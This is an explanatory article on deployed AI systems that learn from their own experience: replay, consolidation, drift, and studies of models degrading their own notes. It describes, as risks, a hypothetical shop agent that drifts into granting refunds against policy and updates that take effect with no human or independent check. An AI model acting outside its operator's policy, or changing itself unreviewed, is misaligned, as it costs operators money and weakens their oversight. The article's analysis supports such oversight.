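# AI systems that update themselves from their own experience after deployment: drift, unchecked consolidation and human review

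## How a deployed AI system can learn from its own experience

A self-updating AI system keeps records of its work while it is in use and later turns some of them into lasting notes or changes to the underlying model. Researchers call learning that continues after deployment *continual learning*. Developers of most AI products instead train, test and release a model, then leave it unchanged until they release the next one.

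The model inside a chatbot or coding assistant is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training sets. A training program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this with a great many examples. Knowledge ends up spread across the weights, so no single weight holds the rules of French spelling. The weights that help with French also help with tax forms, so a change made to improve one can make the other worse.

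After release, training stops and the model's weights are frozen, meaning they do not change during use. The model still responds to its context, the text it is currently processing, so a user can correct it early in a conversation and get better answers by the end. But the correction exists only in that context, and the next conversation starts from the same weights as the last.

Developers freeze weights partly because they have checked them and partly because of cost. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), explained the first reason in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said that people correct a language model in the last stage of training "and then they freeze it after that", and that this keeps its knowledge correct. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model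 Era*, the record of an October 2025 research seminar by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, calls weight updates costly and prone to making a model forget what it has learned. It also says that fully re-evaluating a large model after each of many small adaptations is computationally prohibitive.

Freezing a model's weights also keeps safety test results relevant after deployment. Testers might give a model several thousand inputs and count how often it helps with something it should refuse. Because the weights fix the probability of every answer to every input, those probabilities stay the same throughout deployment and in every copy. The test doesn't cover everything, since users send inputs that no tester thought of and the company may change the instructions or tools around the model. But the deployed model remains the one they tested until the next release, when they can test again. After a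 single *self-update*, a lasting change to a deployed system's notes or weights made from the system's own experience, the system is no longer the one they tested. Changes to notes count because a frozen model with a year of its own notes in its context is answering inputs that nobody tested.

### The case for learning in use

Freezing a model after deployment has an everyday drawback, which Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sleep-Time Training*. A personal agent, meaning a model that acts for a user through tools such as a file system or a calendar, may find out in one session how its user wants reports formatted and then need the same guidance in the next. Many products reduce this problem by storing notes outside the model and retrieving them when they look relevant. This works only when the search finds the right note, the note fits into the context, and the user's request contains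 some cue to look for it. Liu and colleagues compare relying on such notes to consulting a notebook when one would rather have mastered the skill.

The best-known argument for going further is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by Sutton and David Silver, who is known for the Go program AlphaGo. They observe that language models have mostly worked in short episodes, with little or nothing carried over from one to the next, whereas people and animals live in a continuous stream of experience and correct themselves as they go. An agent with its own stream could work towards goals that take months. For example, a health assistant could follow a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices and adjust its advice as trends appear. A fixed system can also become outdated, because it carries on as before when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live. A footnote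 in the essay allows for adaptation by any means, whether through the weights or the context.

By 2026 Sutton was less relaxed. When his interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed out that chatbots already store memories about their users, he answered, "Their weights never change." His reasoning starts from what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and a good approximation has to fit the part of the world the agent is in. That part changes, so the agent has to keep learning. Javed added the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

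This is a good argument for adapting but a weaker one for adapting only in the weights, because many local facts (a client's address, a house style) fit in a paragraph of text. Kanan and colleagues regard learning from context as a way to reduce the need for weight updates, with what builds up in context periodically transferred into the weights. At their seminar, Rahaf Aljundi of Toyota reported results in which learning from context beat both written memories and further training. Notes work badly for skills that nobody can write down in a page of instructions.

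Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn at every moment. According to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), the goal is a model with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In a talk on 19 July 2026, reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton conceded that nobody can build his design yet and that general AI may be five, ten or even twenty years off. According to 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he predicts that within eight years learning from experience will be as widely accepted as large language models are now.

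Silver and Sutton also argue that learning from experience could have safety benefits. They grant that agents acting alone over long periods leave people fewer chances to step in, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may become harder to interpret. But they suggest that a learning agent could notice when its behaviour worries or upsets people, and change it. Users' feedback could also gradually correct a badly chosen goal by adjusting the reward, the signal that the agent learns to increase. Finally, gaining experience in the physical world takes time, as in a drug trial, and this may limit how quickly agents improve.

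That limit hardly applies to software agents, which can have thousands of conversations in a day. How well experience corrects a system's mistakes depends on whose reactions reach the system and whether they are a good guide to what it should have done.

### Record, tag, replay, write

Systems that learn from their own use in 2026 mostly follow a slower routine than the one Oak Lab has in mind. Details vary a great deal, but the routine is a loop:

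1. The system records episodes. An *episode* is the record of one task or conversation: what the system saw, did and got back. Liu and colleagues write it as a sequence that begins with the task, alternates the agent's actions with the results of those actions, and finishes with the reply to the user.
2. It tags some of them. *Tagging* marks an episode as important, so that the system keeps it or returns to it more than to others. The mark may depend on surprise, on success or failure, or on the user's reaction.
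3. In idle time it replays them. *Replay* means going over stored episodes again in order to learn from them, an idea that owes something to research on sleeping brains.
4. It writes down the result, as a note or as a change to the weights. Turning stored episodes into something lasting in this way is *consolidation*.
5. It goes back to work with the new notes or weights, and records what happens.

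*In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) describes a small laboratory version, using a neural network built in two halves. While the network is "awake", each half learns a new task, with examples from earlier tasks mixed in, and then stores the samples that meet a selection rule. While it is "asleep", it receives no new data, and each half trains on what the other half has stored or can generate. The learning rate during sleep is a tenth of the waking rate, to avoid damaging what the network already does well.

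The fifth step, in which the updated system produces the next batch of episodes, separates this loop from ordinary training. When a developer makes a mistake training on a fixed collection of data, the collection stays the same while the developer looks for the mistake. In the loop, if an update makes an agent more likely to do something, the next day's records will contain more instances of it, and so will the material for the next update. The Next Web reports that Oak Lab's methods learn from each moment as it passes without storing or replaying anything, so they skip the middle of the loop. The system's actions still affect what it learns next, but there is no file of episodes for anyone to inspect afterwards.

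### When, where, and checked by what

Self-updating systems differ in when they compute an update, where they store it, and what checks it before it takes effect. These three choices are largely independent of each other, but descriptions of such systems tend to conflate them.

An AI system can update itself during use, as when an agent writes itself a note halfway through a conversation, or offline, while it is serving no users. *Offline consolidation* keeps no user waiting and can use a whole night for computing. It also leaves time for someone to check the update, though nothing requires them to.

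Whether a system stores what it learns as text or in its weights determines what people can do about a mistake. Anyone can open a note, see that a line is wrong and delete it. A change spread over four billion weights can't be deleted this way, and in practice people find out what it did by running the new model and watching how it behaves.

A *gate* is a test or decision that an update must pass before it takes effect. A system may have no gate, or the gate may be the system's own opinion of its work, another model's opinion, a suite of tests or a person's approval. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey, lists independent validation among the field's central constraints, and an experiment from November 2026 suggests why. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) had models repeatedly rewrite experts' how-to documents, with no task, trial run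 or judgment between rounds. After thirty rounds, agents that used the documents scored 15 points lower on average on SkillsBench, a test of such documents.

Testing updates before keeping them does not necessarily filter out the harmful ones. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, examined seven methods in which a model proposes new prompts, skills or memories and the system keeps those that score higher. Some proposals were helpful, but selection by score was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones, so errors accumulated over the rounds. This is less surprising given how noisy the scores can be. If an agent passes about half of a hundred tasks, the standard error of its score is five percentage points, and that of the difference between two versions is about seven, assuming the runs are independent. Detecting a real gain of two points with reasonable confidence would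 take roughly 5,000 tasks.

It also matters what the check looks at. Liu and colleagues train an agent's weights every night on that day's episodes, and they are careful about the training material. A second model rewrites the day's flawed episodes into corrected ones. The procedure then runs the corrected actions again in the simulated services where the agent works, and admits an example only if it passes a set of automatic tests. All of this concerns the ingredients. In their notation the update is

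$$\theta_{d+1} = U(\theta_d, \mathcal{H}_d; B_d)$$

where $\theta_d$ stands for the weights on day $d$, $\mathcal{H}_d$ for that day's episodes, $B_d$ for the night's computing budget, and $U$ for the training procedure. Whatever weights come out of $U$ go to work the next morning. Each day starts from the last *checkpoint* (saved copy of the weights) of the night before, and nobody compares checkpoints and picks one. Liu and colleagues do measure the results, and the results are good, but those measurements have no say in whether an update takes effect.

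The update is offline and based on checked examples, but it is still an *unsupervised weight update*, meaning a change to the weights that takes effect without a person or an independent test having accepted it. ("Unsupervised" here refers to the lack of approval; Liu and colleagues do use supervised training in the technical sense.) This does no harm in a simulation with an invented user, but it could in an agent with access to somebody's bank account, because correct examples can still teach a model something nobody intended or damage a skill the examples don't cover.

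| System | When | Where | What checks the update before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary new model release | Offline | Weights | The developer's tests and staff |
| An agent that writes itself a note mid-conversation | During use | Text | Often nothing |
| Repeated rewriting of skills, in Chen | Offline | Text | Nothing |
| Proposed prompts, skills and memories, in Ren | Offline | Text | A test score |
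| Overnight training, in Liu and colleagues | Offline | Weights | Nothing; the checks cover only the training examples |
| Oak Lab's planned agent, in Sequoia Capital's interview | During use | Weights | The system itself, if the plan works |

### Drift, entrenchment and forgetting

Suppose an AI agent answers customers for a shop that allows refunds for thirty days. An upset customer writes on day forty-one, the agent grants a refund anyway, and the customer thanks it warmly. The system records the episode accurately, and a tagging rule that favours episodes with satisfied customers keeps it. That night the system replays the episode and stores the lesson that a quick refund is good practice with an upset customer. Nothing outside the system has compared this lesson with the shop's refund policy. This is *unverified consolidation*, the consolidation of episodes or lessons that nothing outside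 the system has checked for correctness.

Silver and Sutton hope that signals like the customer's thanks will keep an agent behaving well. Here the thanks encourages the wrong behavior, because the shop, which loses money, takes no part in the conversation.

Over the following weeks the agent gives more late refunds and receives more thanks. *Drift* is the gradual movement of behaviour away from the version that people tested and approved. It is easy to miss if the shop compares each week's agent only with the previous week's. If the share of late requests that end in a refund rises by one percentage point a week, each weekly comparison will show a rise of only one point, while a comparison with a fixed, approved *reference version* would show 26 points after half a year. Drift can also happen without a misleading customer. In Chen's experiment the rewriting pulled each document towards what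 the model would have written unprompted, and the first things lost were those the model would not have come up with by itself. A shop's own rules, with their odd exceptions, are also things a model would not come up with by itself.

*Entrenchment* means that an error becomes harder to correct because later learning builds on it. By the second month, the agent may have stored further lessons, such as offering the refund before calling a supervisor, or mentioning it early to save time. A manager who deletes the original note leaves these in place, along with dozens of recorded episodes that the system can use to learn the same lesson again. If the lesson went into the weights, there is no note to delete. The shop can restore an earlier version (a *rollback*), but somebody first has to work out when the trouble began, and the shop also loses everything useful the agent has learned since then.

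*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones. The shop's agent might get worse at customs forms after training on a month of refund conversations, even if its records contain no false lessons. This happens because the skills share the same weights. According to Javed, naively updating a whole model on one example damages its existing knowledge. He says the coding company Cursor avoids this by gathering data from many users and updating on the whole batch. An agent with one user and a single stream of events cannot do this.

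Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He proposes that a network learn a separate learning rate for every weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives, and that it keep adding randomly initialised units for new learning to use. Javed doubts that anyone could simply switch this on in an existing model, because the network has to learn its learning rates from the start, so for current language models the method remains a proposal. Researchers also disagree about how serious forgetting is. One talk at the seminar that Kanan and colleagues record was titled "The Myth of Catastrophic Forgetting", and Kanan argued that minimising forgetting is the wrong aim. He would rather maximise the competence a model keeps, and what it carries over to new tasks, for a given amount of computing.

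Even on that view, someone has to measure what the model has kept. A test of refund conversations will not show that the model has become worse at customs forms, and the shop cannot know in advance which skill a night's training will disturb. The seminar's organisers therefore ask for more efficient ways to measure forgetting while a model is still adapting.

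## Tagging surprising episodes and replaying them

An agent soon records more episodes than it can replay overnight, so its designers need a rule for choosing among them. Research systems commonly favour surprising episodes, meaning those the model predicted badly. Designers often cite the brain as support. There is good evidence that brains replay some experiences more than others, but little evidence that they favour the true ones.

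### Fast and slow memory in the brain

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains need two memory systems that learn at different speeds. As Mouchon (2026) summarises the theory in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, the hippocampus quickly records individual events and keeps them separate. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from a mixture of new and old events during offline replay. This mixture protects against catastrophic forgetting.

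Two years later Uwe Frey and Richard Morris described how a nerve cell might mark a single connection for lasting change. In slices of rat hippocampus, weak stimulation normally strengthens a connection for only a few hours. They found that the strengthening lasted if strong stimulation had already reached the same cells through other connections. They proposed that the weak stimulation leaves a short-lived tag, which captures proteins the cell makes in response to the strong stimulation. If so, a weak memory could last because something striking happened at about the same time, even if the memory itself was unimportant. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Language Models Need Sleep* as support for a rapid phase of consolidation soon after learning, which is followed by a slower phase during sleep.

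Yang, Sun and colleagues looked for tags on whole episodes in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024). They recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons at once in mice that ran laps of a figure-of-eight maze for water. The pattern of activity shifted gradually from lap to lap, so the researchers could work out which lap a burst of firing represented. When a mouse stopped to drink, its hippocampus sometimes produced a sharp-wave ripple, a brief burst of synchronised firing that can replay a stretch of experience at high speed. These ripples most often represented the lap the mouse was on. The laps that appeared most often in waking ripples also appeared most often in the sleep that followed, with a correlation of 0.86 across 16 sessions in five mice.

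The researchers suggest that waking ripples are the tag. This is still a hypothesis, because they observed the ripples without blocking them. However, the review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that disrupting ripples while rodents sleep after training impairs their spatial memory.

The tag does not seem to be surprise alone. Every lap in the mouse experiment took place in the same maze, and Yang and colleagues argue that differences in novelty or reward cannot explain which laps were replayed in sleep. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, recorded rats on two tracks and found that sleep replay of a track fell as the track became familiar but rose with the number of laps a rat had run on it. A rule based on surprise would predict the fall with familiarity but probably not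 the rise with laps.

In *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) tested whether sleep weeds out false memories in 488 young adults. Each person saw 20 lists of eight related words, such as "nurse", "hospital" and "sick", each built around an obvious word that never appeared ("doctor"). Some participants recalled the words about twelve hours later, after either a night's sleep or a day awake. Those who had slept recalled more of the 160 real words, 17.3 on average against 13.4. They also falsely recalled slightly more of the 20 missing words, 2.73 against 2.51, but wrote down fewer other wrong words.

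That last difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the stray words, and an additional Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?* (Newbury and Monaghan, 2018), also found no overall effect of sleep on false memories, though results depended on list length and test type. So the brain analogy is no reason to expect offline replay to remove a plausible error.

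### Prioritised replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard algorithm for choosing what to replay, developed at Google DeepMind for agents that learn to play Atari games. The agents stored their last million transitions, which are single steps of play consisting of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Earlier agents drew transitions from this memory at random and replayed each about eight times.

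Random replay is inefficient when successes are rare. Schaul and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world in which an agent earns a reward only by choosing correctly at each of $n$ positions in a row, and any mistake ends the attempt. Random play succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or on average once in 65,536 attempts for sixteen positions. The memory fills with near-identical failures, so random replay rarely selects the one success that could teach the agent something.

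Their solution gives every transition $i$ a priority $p_i$, based on the agent's prediction error. Before a step the agent has an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Afterwards it has the reward it received and an estimate for the new situation, and the gap between the two is the error. The priority is the size of this error plus a tiny constant, so that no transition drops out completely. The chance of replaying transition $i$ is then

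$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum runs over everything in memory. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 makes all transitions equally likely, and setting it to 1 makes the chance proportional to the priority. After trying several values on eight games, they settled on 0.6. A new transition enters with the highest priority so far, and each time the agent replays one, it replaces the old priority with the current error.

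Replaying some transitions more than others distorts what the agent learns, because rare events come to look common. To offset this, the algorithm multiplies each update by a correction weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in memory, and then divides all the weights by the largest so that none exceeds 1. With $\beta = 1$ the correction fully offsets the uneven sampling. Schaul and colleagues start at 0.4 and reach 1 only at the end of training, on the reasoning that the distortion matters most when the agent is about to settle on its final behaviour.

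Prioritised replay beat random replay on 41 of 49 games. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same two formulas to training language models. But the 2015 paper notes that prediction error is a poor way to choose what to replay when rewards are noisy. For example, a slot machine that pays out at random keeps surprising an agent that has nothing more to learn from it.

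### One false episode among a hundred

Unlike Atari games, customers sometimes lie to the agent. Suppose the shop agent with the thirty-day refund rule has stored 100 episodes. In one of them, a customer falsely states that the shop now accepts returns for sixty days, and nobody in the conversation corrects this. The claim clashes with what the agent has learned from the other 99 episodes, so this episode gets a priority of 20, while the others get 1 each.

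With random replay, the false episode would get 1% of the replays. With $\alpha = 0.6$, its priority counts as $20^{0.6}$, or about 6.03, and its share is $6.03 / (99 + 6.03)$, about 5.7%. With $\alpha = 1$, the share is $20/119$, or about 16.8%. In a night of 1,000 replays, the system would replay the customer's claim about 10, 57 or 168 times, respectively. The claim's early influence would be greater than its share of replays, because a larger error produces a larger update each time.

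The correction weights can at most reduce the false episode's influence to that of a true one, because the formula doesn't account for whether an episode is true. With full correction ($\beta = 1$) and $\alpha = 0.6$, each replay of the false episode counts about a sixth as much as a replay of an ordinary one, which brings its weighted share back to 1%. At the starting value of $\beta = 0.4$, its share is about 2.9%.

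Now suppose that each replay halves the false episode's priority while the others stay at 1. After five replays, its priority has fallen from 20 to about 0.6, and the episode looks more ordinary than the true ones because the model has come to expect sixty-day returns. Surprise measures the distance between a record and the model's expectations, and this distance shrinks whether the model learns a falsehood or a fact. So a low surprise score cannot show that a record is true, because the model may have already absorbed a false one.

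This method allows some self-correction. Once the model predicts sixty days, a new episode in which a supervisor enforces the thirty-day limit will count as surprising and get extra replay. This depends on such episodes continuing to arrive, and an agent that grants every late refund without asking a supervisor won't produce many.

### Surprising text in SuRe

Language models come with a convenient measure of surprise, because they assign a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, score a sequence of $T$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ by

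$$s(z) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The score would be about 0.7 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave every token a probability of one in a hundred. SuRe is a method for teaching a model a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. It stores the highest-scoring examples from each task in a memory that holds 2% of the total data, with an equal quota for each task. While the model trains on later tasks, SuRe mixes in randomly chosen examples from this memory at regular intervals. Surprise therefore affects which examples are stored, but not how often they are replayed.

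The updates go into adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. A fast adapter learns directly from the examples. After each step, a slow adapter moves part of the way towards the fast one, typically half a percent, and the deployed model uses only the slow adapter. A change therefore has to persist for a couple of hundred steps before it has much effect. This filters out random noise, but probably not a false example in the memory, because the system keeps replaying it.

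Hazard and colleagues tested SuRe on T5, an older Google language model, using fifteen datasets of language tasks. Training on them one after another with no protection left an average accuracy of 7.4%. Replaying randomly kept examples raised this to 69.1%, and keeping the most surprising ones instead raised it to 72.1%. Adding the slow adapter brought random replay to 72.5% and surprise-based replay to 75.1%, close to the 76.3% of a model trained on all the datasets together.

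Part of SuRe's advantage over random replay came from using information about where each task ends and the next begins. When Hazard and colleagues gave random selection the same information and quotas, the benefit of selecting by surprise shrank to 0.9 points, or 1.3 with the slow adapter, at the highest replay rate they tried. Two earlier comparisons they cite found that selecting by surprise did worse than random selection. It looks like a modest improvement that depends on the details of the method and the comparison.

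SuRe does not test whether an example is correct. It trains on the answers supplied with the datasets as given. The score would also be of little use for finding errors, because it averages over the whole sequence. In a passage of 100 tokens, one wrong figure to which the model assigned a probability of one in ten thousand adds only about 0.09 to the score. Unusual spelling or an unfamiliar subject would add far more, so SuRe can miss a fluent but false text and tag an accurate one that is oddly written.

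Hazard and colleagues also tried updating an example's score at each replay, so that examples the model had learned would lose their places. Accuracy fell slightly, to 71.4%, and the main version keeps the original scores. A bad example can therefore keep its place because it was surprising when first scored, even if it no longer is.

### Facts that a user teaches

Mouchon built two proof-of-concept systems around surprise, keeping the large pretrained models in both frozen. The first classifies images. A small predictor tries to reconstruct the frozen model's numerical description of an image from a partly hidden view, and its error is the surprise score. If the score passes a threshold, the system stores the description. In periodic "sleep" phases, it replays the stored descriptions to train a simple classifier.

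Mouchon trained this system on 1,000 image categories in 50 batches and tested it on the five oldest batches. With one of the two frozen models he tried, it recognised 65.8% of the old images without replay and 83.5% with it. Training on everything at once gave 84.4%. Replaying only the five most recent batches gave 41.2%, far worse than no replay, because the recent material displaced the old. Agents that train every night on recent work alone run the same risk. Selecting images by surprise mainly saved storage. Storing only the surprising images took half the space and did as well as storing all of them (84.2% against 83.7%, from single runs).

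The second system answers questions about pictures and facts, and a user can teach it new ones. It has three tiers of memory: a working memory for the current conversation, a "hippocampus" for what the user has recently taught it, and a "neocortex" for consolidated facts. A detector separate from the language model scores how new a topic is relative to what is in memory. If the score is below 0.35, the system tells the model that the topic is known, and the model answers confidently. Between 0.35 and 0.65, the model hedges. Above 0.65, the model says that the topic is new to it and asks the user to explain. The system then has the model judge whether the user's reply states a fact worth remembering and, if so, stores the explanation. A sleep phase later moves recent facts from the hippocampus to the neocortex and empties the hippocampus.

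To test consolidation, Mouchon taught the system fifty facts, once each, ran a sleep phase and cleared the conversation. Over five runs, the system then answered an average of 99.2% of questions about the facts correctly, while the same model without the memory answered none correctly. The test measures how faithfully the system stores what it is taught, so fifty falsehoods would give the same result if the scoring treated them as correct.

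Mouchon's design does not check whether the user is right, and it gives the model each stored fact with an instruction to let that fact override the model's own belief. In Mouchon's demonstration, the model gives the height of Mont Blanc as 4,810 metres until a user corrects it to 4,806. A system that people can correct should accept such a change, but a user who said 3,806 metres could replace a nearly right answer with a badly wrong one in the same way.

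Afterwards the detector would treat the height of Mont Blanc as familiar, since concepts that users have taught score about 0.14 and new ones about 1.0, and the model would confidently give the wrong height. The detector separated taught from untaught concepts with a score of 0.966, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.618 for the model's own stated confidence. It is useful for detecting whether someone has taught the system something, but it doesn't check whether what they taught is true.

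Sleep also seems to make the model less clear about where a fact came from. In a small probe with eight facts and three runs, the model spoke of a fact as established knowledge 71% of the time after sleep, up from 42% before. It still always attributed the fact to its memory rather than its original training, and Mouchon calls the result preliminary. If it holds up, the system will express the least doubt about the facts it learned longest ago, which users can no longer check against the original conversation.

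### Dreams that earn a reward

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, consolidate into the weights, and much of what their model rehearses never happened. Their design, which they first made public in September 2025, divides the model's memory into blocks that update at different rates. When a fast block is due for an update that would erase some of what it holds, the model stops taking in new data and passes that knowledge to the next, slower block:

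1. The procedure computes the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and trains only those, so that the updated model will behave like the old one. The old model acts as the teacher and generates text. The new one learns to match the teacher's token probabilities and to continue its text in a similar way.
3. It applies the update, switches on the new weights and clears temporary ones from the fast block.

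No step of this process tags particular episodes as important. The training rewards output that resembles the old model's, so a successful transfer carries over the old model's mistakes along with its knowledge. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar title, doesn't use tags either. Its model goes over everything in its context several times, writes it into a fixed-size memory and then clears the context.

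Selection happens in the second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming. The model writes several training texts about a passage, while the procedure mixes in a randomly chosen part of the network to encourage unusual combinations. The procedure then keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones for variety. This resembles tagging by surprise, since a text that the model already predicts well would change the weights little. The procedure trains a separate copy of the model on each remaining text and tests that copy on a task. The text earns a reward of 1 if the copy does better than before and 0 otherwise, and the model learns to write more texts like those that earn rewards.

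Behrouz and colleagues measured how well a model could answer questions about passages from a reading-comprehension dataset without the passage in front of it. The original model got 31.9% right, and ordinary training on a passage raised this only to 33.4%. SEAL, a 2025 method in which a model also writes its own training data, reached 46.7%, and the full sleep procedure reached 48.9%. Removing dreaming from the full procedure lowered its score to 35.7%, while removing the selection of high-impact texts lowered it only to 47.1%. The pattern was the same when the model learned 200 passages together. As in Mouchon's image system, rehearsal accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing what to rehearse adds a little.

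Of the three language-model designs, this is the only one with something like an outside test. The questions and answers come from a published dataset, and a dream that garbles its passage is likely to lower the score and earn no reward. But the test only checks whether the dream is faithful to the passage. If the passage gives the wrong year for a battle, the answer key will too, and a dream that repeats the error will earn the reward. A deployed agent would face a more basic problem, because nobody has written an answer key for its recent conversations with customers.

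## What happens when a model keeps rewriting its own notes

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language models correct solutions to learn from, but the lessons the models wrote down still got worse as they kept revising them. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, models had no new evidence when they spoiled experts' documents by rewriting them.

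The agents in these experiments have frozen weights and learn only through text. After a task, a model reads the record of what the agent did and turns it into a lesson, for example that cooling an object requires the fridge. The lesson goes into a store of notes, which the agent has in its context during later tasks. As the agent completes more tasks, the model revises the store by merging, rewording and dropping notes. Several published methods work roughly this way, including Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE (*Agentic Context Engineering*, 2025).

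### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

The main experiment uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the model has to write a short program that makes the same change to new grids. The researchers built the puzzles from six rules for choosing objects in a grid (the largest ones, say, or those inside a frame) and seven changes to make to those objects, such as recolouring or mirroring them. They therefore know which rule each puzzle uses and can see when a note confuses two rules.

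GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any notes. The researchers then showed it the same 19 puzzles one at a time, each with a correct program, and had it update its notes after each. After ten passes, or 190 updates, it solved only 10 of the 19 with its notes in front of it. When it instead wrote its notes from all 19 puzzles at once, it solved 18. Over ten repeats of the experiment, the averages were 55.8% for notes updated one puzzle at a time and 70.0% for notes written in one go. (The paper's abstract has GPT-5.4 failing on 54% of the puzzles, but according to the tables it solves about 54%.)

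The starting point of 100% is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues later widened the set to the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without notes in at least half of ten runs, and it averaged 58.5% on them. If the original 19 are among the 33, they can't have averaged more than about 65%, even if the other 14 all scored the minimum of 50%. So GPT-5.4 probably solved some of the 19 by luck the first time, and some of the fall would have happened without any notes.

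On the larger set, which gives better evidence, the average was 55.1% with notes from one pass and 38.5% with notes from ten. The first pass lowered the average by only three points, but it also changed which puzzles the model could solve, and the average alone doesn't show that. With notes from the first pass, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If it had even odds of solving a given puzzle, that would happen about one time in a thousand. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time.

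### Longer runs and newer models

The notes usually helped at first. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simulated school science experiments through text, the researchers updated the notes with four episodes at a time. Scores peaked around the twentieth step and then fell until the hundredth, whatever the size of the store, and sometimes ended lower than with no notes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using notes from Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 when the notes drew on 8 episodes, but 0.20 when they drew on 128, the same as an agent without notes.

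The pattern also appeared when newer models managed their own notes. The researchers tested a general-purpose coding agent on 50 puzzles and let it inspect, revise and delete its notes freely.

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

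Each puzzle is worth two points, and measuring from the best of several checkpoints somewhat exaggerates the later fall in scores. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished above its starting score, so its notes still helped. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 11 fewer puzzles than at their peak, a drop that is hard to attribute to noise.

### Which part of the update does the damage

To rule out the possibility that the later episodes were less useful or more confusing, the researchers gave the model the same episodes in two ways. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, notes built up batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes written from all the episodes in one pass.

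The researchers then restricted what the model could do in each update. GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles with solutions, one at a time, and had to consolidate its notes after each one.

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes (the usual method) | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but never rewords them | 64.0% |
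| Only adds notes, and cannot see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Writes no notes and keeps the raw episodes | 76.6% |

Without any memory, accuracy was 38.6%, so 400 correct solutions had brought the usual method less than five points.

The figures only partly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding it gained 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation of the usual method across ten runs. Hiding the earlier notes as well gained another 20 points. At this pace of updating, much of the harm seems to come from the model reading its old notes while it writes new ones, so that an early mistake affects how it interprets the next episode. Letting the model delete notes also gained 14 points.

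Hiding the old notes is useful for diagnosis but is a poor design. The model cannot see what it has already written, so it writes the same things again. With eight episodes per update, it accumulated almost five times as many notes as when it could see the old ones, until they no longer fitted into its context. It also scored slightly lower, perhaps because old notes help a model place new material when it updates less often.

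The best notes still scored lower than the raw episodes (70.0% against 76.6%). The researchers interpret this gap as information the model lost when it first summarised an episode, but it may have more to do with the difference between code and prose. The raw episodes that scored 76.6% contained working programs, while raw episodes in ordinary language scored 70.4%.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. One was that long contexts confuse the model, but padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by only 2.2 and 3.6 points. The other was a poor prompt, so they ran an automatic prompt optimiser on an agent whose notes had deteriorated. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt included an instruction to treat the notes as a tentative hint and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

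### How good notes go bad

Zhang and colleagues traced individual notes through many updates and found three kinds of failure.

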